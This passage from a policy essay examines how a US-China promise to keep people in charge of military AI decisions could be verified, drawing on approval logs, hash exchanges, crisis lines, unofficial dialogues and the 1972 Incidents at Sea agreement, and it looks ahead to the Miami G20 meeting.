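Approval records come closest to what Bessent described, because they concern the human decision itself. The best guide to what they could prove comes from work on civilian AI. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) considers a firm that says "a person approves every external email" its AI agent sends. To make this claim checkable, the firm must specify the exact policy, the emails and period covered, the records that would settle the claim, and who writes each record. An auditor can then find the claim supported, contradicted or undecidable.

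In their invented example, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm an email, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of permitting it. If the server's records are complete, that one email contradicts the claim for the whole month. Supporting the claim is much harder, because the auditor needs proof from a system the agent does not control that the records cover every email.

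A military version might be "a person approved every attack on a crewed ship in March". Normally the attacker would hold all the records, but in a clash between the United States and China, the country under attack would have its own record of when and where missiles hit its ships. If China counted attacks on twelve ships and the United States could produce approvals for only eleven, the United States would have to explain the twelfth attack.

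China would also want to know that nobody had written the approvals afterwards. Computers can reduce a file of any size to a short code, called a hash, that changes if anyone alters the file. Each military could send the other a hash of its approval log every night. With suitable precautions, the hash would not reveal the log's contents. If the two sides opened one day's log after an incident, that night's hash would expose any later changes. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a similar arrangement for AI developers, who would keep their logs locally and open them only after an incident. It also discusses releasing logs after a delay, which might suit armed forces because some secrets matter less once an operation is over.

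A hash cannot reveal an attack that nobody recorded, or an approval that was false when it was recorded. Zhao and colleagues also accept that no record can show what the approver understood. A colonel who approved 200 targets without reading them would leave a perfect log, although its timestamps would show that the approvals were rushed.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, another contributor to Sisson's collection, makes the same complaint about many systems that supposedly have a person in or on the loop. He writes that the human role is often reduced to "formal approval or symbolic oversight" and that control has to be demonstrable. His own government, however, has published no way to demonstrate it.

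Neither military is likely to exchange such records soon, and both would stop exchanging them in a war. The records would be most useful after a single disputed shot in peacetime, when both governments want to avoid a war and each needs evidence that the other did not intend to start one.

### Inquiries, crisis lines and unofficial talks

After such a shot, a joint inquiry could compare the drone's log with both sides' radar tracks and radio recordings. But whoever holds the wreckage can hide it. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Soviet divers found the flight recorders within weeks, but Moscow kept this secret until 1992. Washington has not published its findings on the strike at Minab, so it would probably be reluctant to open its targeting files to China.

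A crisis line is faster but provides only the other government's unverified account. That account may still help if it explains a malfunction before anyone retaliates. But the other side has to answer. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

Progress since then has been slow. Indo-Pacific Defense Forum's *U.S., China seek direct military communications to 'deconflict and de-escalate'* (2025) reports that Hegseth and Dong Jun agreed in November 2025 to set up channels between their armed forces and to meet again to settle the details. Ten months later, the two governments were still promising to speed up work on crisis communications. Kahl suggests adding a way to verify text and voice messages, so that neither side mistakes an AI-generated fake for a real message from the other's minister.

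Unofficial talks have lasted better than official ones. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have brought together experts on AI and national security since October 2019. Two private foundations paid for the meetings, which took place in neutral countries and continued through the pandemic and a change of US president, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024). The work was still going on in June 2026, when the Tsinghua center published *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). In September, Brookings published another pair of American and Chinese views, *Advancing human control of military AI*.

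Although these experts cannot inspect anything or commit their governments, they can discuss an awkward case, such as a jammed drone, without either government having to admit that it owns one. They can also draft wording that officials may later use. Kahl's list includes a pledge that in routine peacetime encounters, such as one warship shadowing another, any use of weapons would need "affirmative human authorization". This pledge is narrower than Bessent's rule, but a navy could turn it into an order without first defining a "major" action.

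### The Incidents at Sea agreement

Two rival navies have followed rules without inspectors before. In the 1960s American and Soviet ships often steered at each other to show that they would not give way. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker scraped against Soviet warships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber flew low past the American carrier Essex and crashed into the sea, killing the bomber's crew.

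The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in Moscow in May 1972. It required ships to keep clear of each other and use agreed signals. It banned them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side, and from shining searchlights at a ship's bridge. Each side had to give notice of activities that might endanger ships or aircraft. The agreement set no minimum distance between ships and did not provide for inspectors. Naval attachés passed on complaints, and officers from both navies met every year to review them.

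Serious incidents became much rarer after the agreement, though it may not explain the whole decline, because American-Soviet relations also improved in the early 1970s. During the Middle East war of October 1973, well over a hundred American and Soviet ships crowded the Mediterranean without a clash. Some breaches still occurred. In 1984 a Soviet carrier fired flares at an American frigate, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in a dispute over the right to pass through Soviet waters.

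The agreement needed no inspectors because a captain could see a breach from the bridge. If a Soviet destroyer cut across an American ship's bow, both crews saw it and often photographed it. Both navies also faced the same danger, and neither had to give up a weapon. The Shenzhen understanding lacks the advantage of visible breaches, because an American crew could see a Chinese drone dive towards them but not whether a person had sent it.

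Rules about how drones behave near the other side's ships would therefore be easier to monitor than rules about who decides, because radar shows a drone's distance, speed and course. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* explains that existing agreements don't cover drones. A Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone and flew in front of it, which would have violated the Incidents at Sea agreement if the drone had carried a crew. The article proposes amending existing US–China agreements to cover uncrewed vehicles, though it concedes that successful confidence-building measures have been rare. Such an amendment would prevent some collisions but would not fulfill Bessent's promise about human involvement.

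### How experts and the press reacted

Hardly any named experts seem to have commented publicly on the Shenzhen understanding by early December. Most news coverage repeated Bessent's interview. Analysts had no text to study, which may partly explain their silence. But several had already taken positions on similar promises, and their arguments apply fairly directly to this one.

People on both sides have made the case for treating such a promise as a useful first step. Kahl accepts that verifiable agreements on military AI may be hard to reach, but writes that "hard, narrow paths do not imply hopeless, closed ones". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua calls the Lima pledge a valuable precedent because it showed that rivals can agree on the gravest matters. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute argued in DigiChina's forum in May that powerful new models require guardrails and crisis channels,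 not only more export controls. The strongest objection is that a first step has little value without further ones, and two years after Lima, the pledge had produced no public follow-up on nuclear weapons.

The headline of the TechRadar article by Udinmwen, a technology journalist, complained that the promise is empty without detail. Sun's demand for demonstrable control supports that complaint. Supporters could answer that the Incidents at Sea agreement was also loose, since it set no minimum distance, and that naval officers clarified what it required by arguing over real cases every year. That answer will be convincing only once American and Chinese officers have a similar annual meeting.

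An obvious objection is that the understanding is harmful because it restrains only the side that obeys it, but no prominent critic appears to have argued this publicly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* makes the general point that one-sided restraint could leave a country at a disadvantage. An American critic could add that Congress, reporters and courts might expose a breach by the Pentagon, while China's army faces no comparable outside scrutiny.

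This objection is weaker against Bessent's wording, which restricts only use, than it would be against a ban on building autonomous weapons. If China broke the promise, American commanders could ask to lift the restriction the same day. The side that obeyed would still risk losing the first engagement, so it would want defences it could use without waiting, such as automatic guns on ships.

### What the Miami meeting could add

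The G20 summit takes place in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend and meet him there, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Foreign minister Sergei Lavrov will represent Russia, so Trump, Xi and Putin will not repeat their three-way talks.

No official seems to have publicly put military AI on the agenda. The known topic is still trade, including tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country, according to AsiaOne. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view", but he was speaking of the relationship as a whole. The G20 summit may leave the two leaders some time to talk. Citing unnamed sources, Patrick (2026) reported in July, in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, that Washington had cut back the G20's agenda and saw the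 summit as a setting for the two presidents to meet.

The easiest step would be to publish the same sentence about military decisions in both readouts, as Biden and Xi did in Lima. This would establish that China had made the promise, though it would not make compliance easier to check. They could also name the officials who will work on definitions, and include military officers among them. Lyons, a West Point graduate and combat veteran, called in May for a cabinet-level session on limits for military AI before the end of the year (*The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing*, 2026). Miami is the last scheduled chance to hold that session or at least set a date.

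If the leaders wanted a rule that their forces could follow immediately, Kahl's pledge on peacetime encounters would be the best candidate. American and Chinese ships and aircraft meet often, so both navies would soon have real cases to discuss. The pledge would take away little combat power, because it would not apply in a war. Neither side could see who authorised a shot, but peacetime shots would be rare enough for each to justify an inquiry. Tariffs will probably take up most of the meeting, though, and defence officials would need to prepare a pledge this specific. There has been no public sign that they are doing so.
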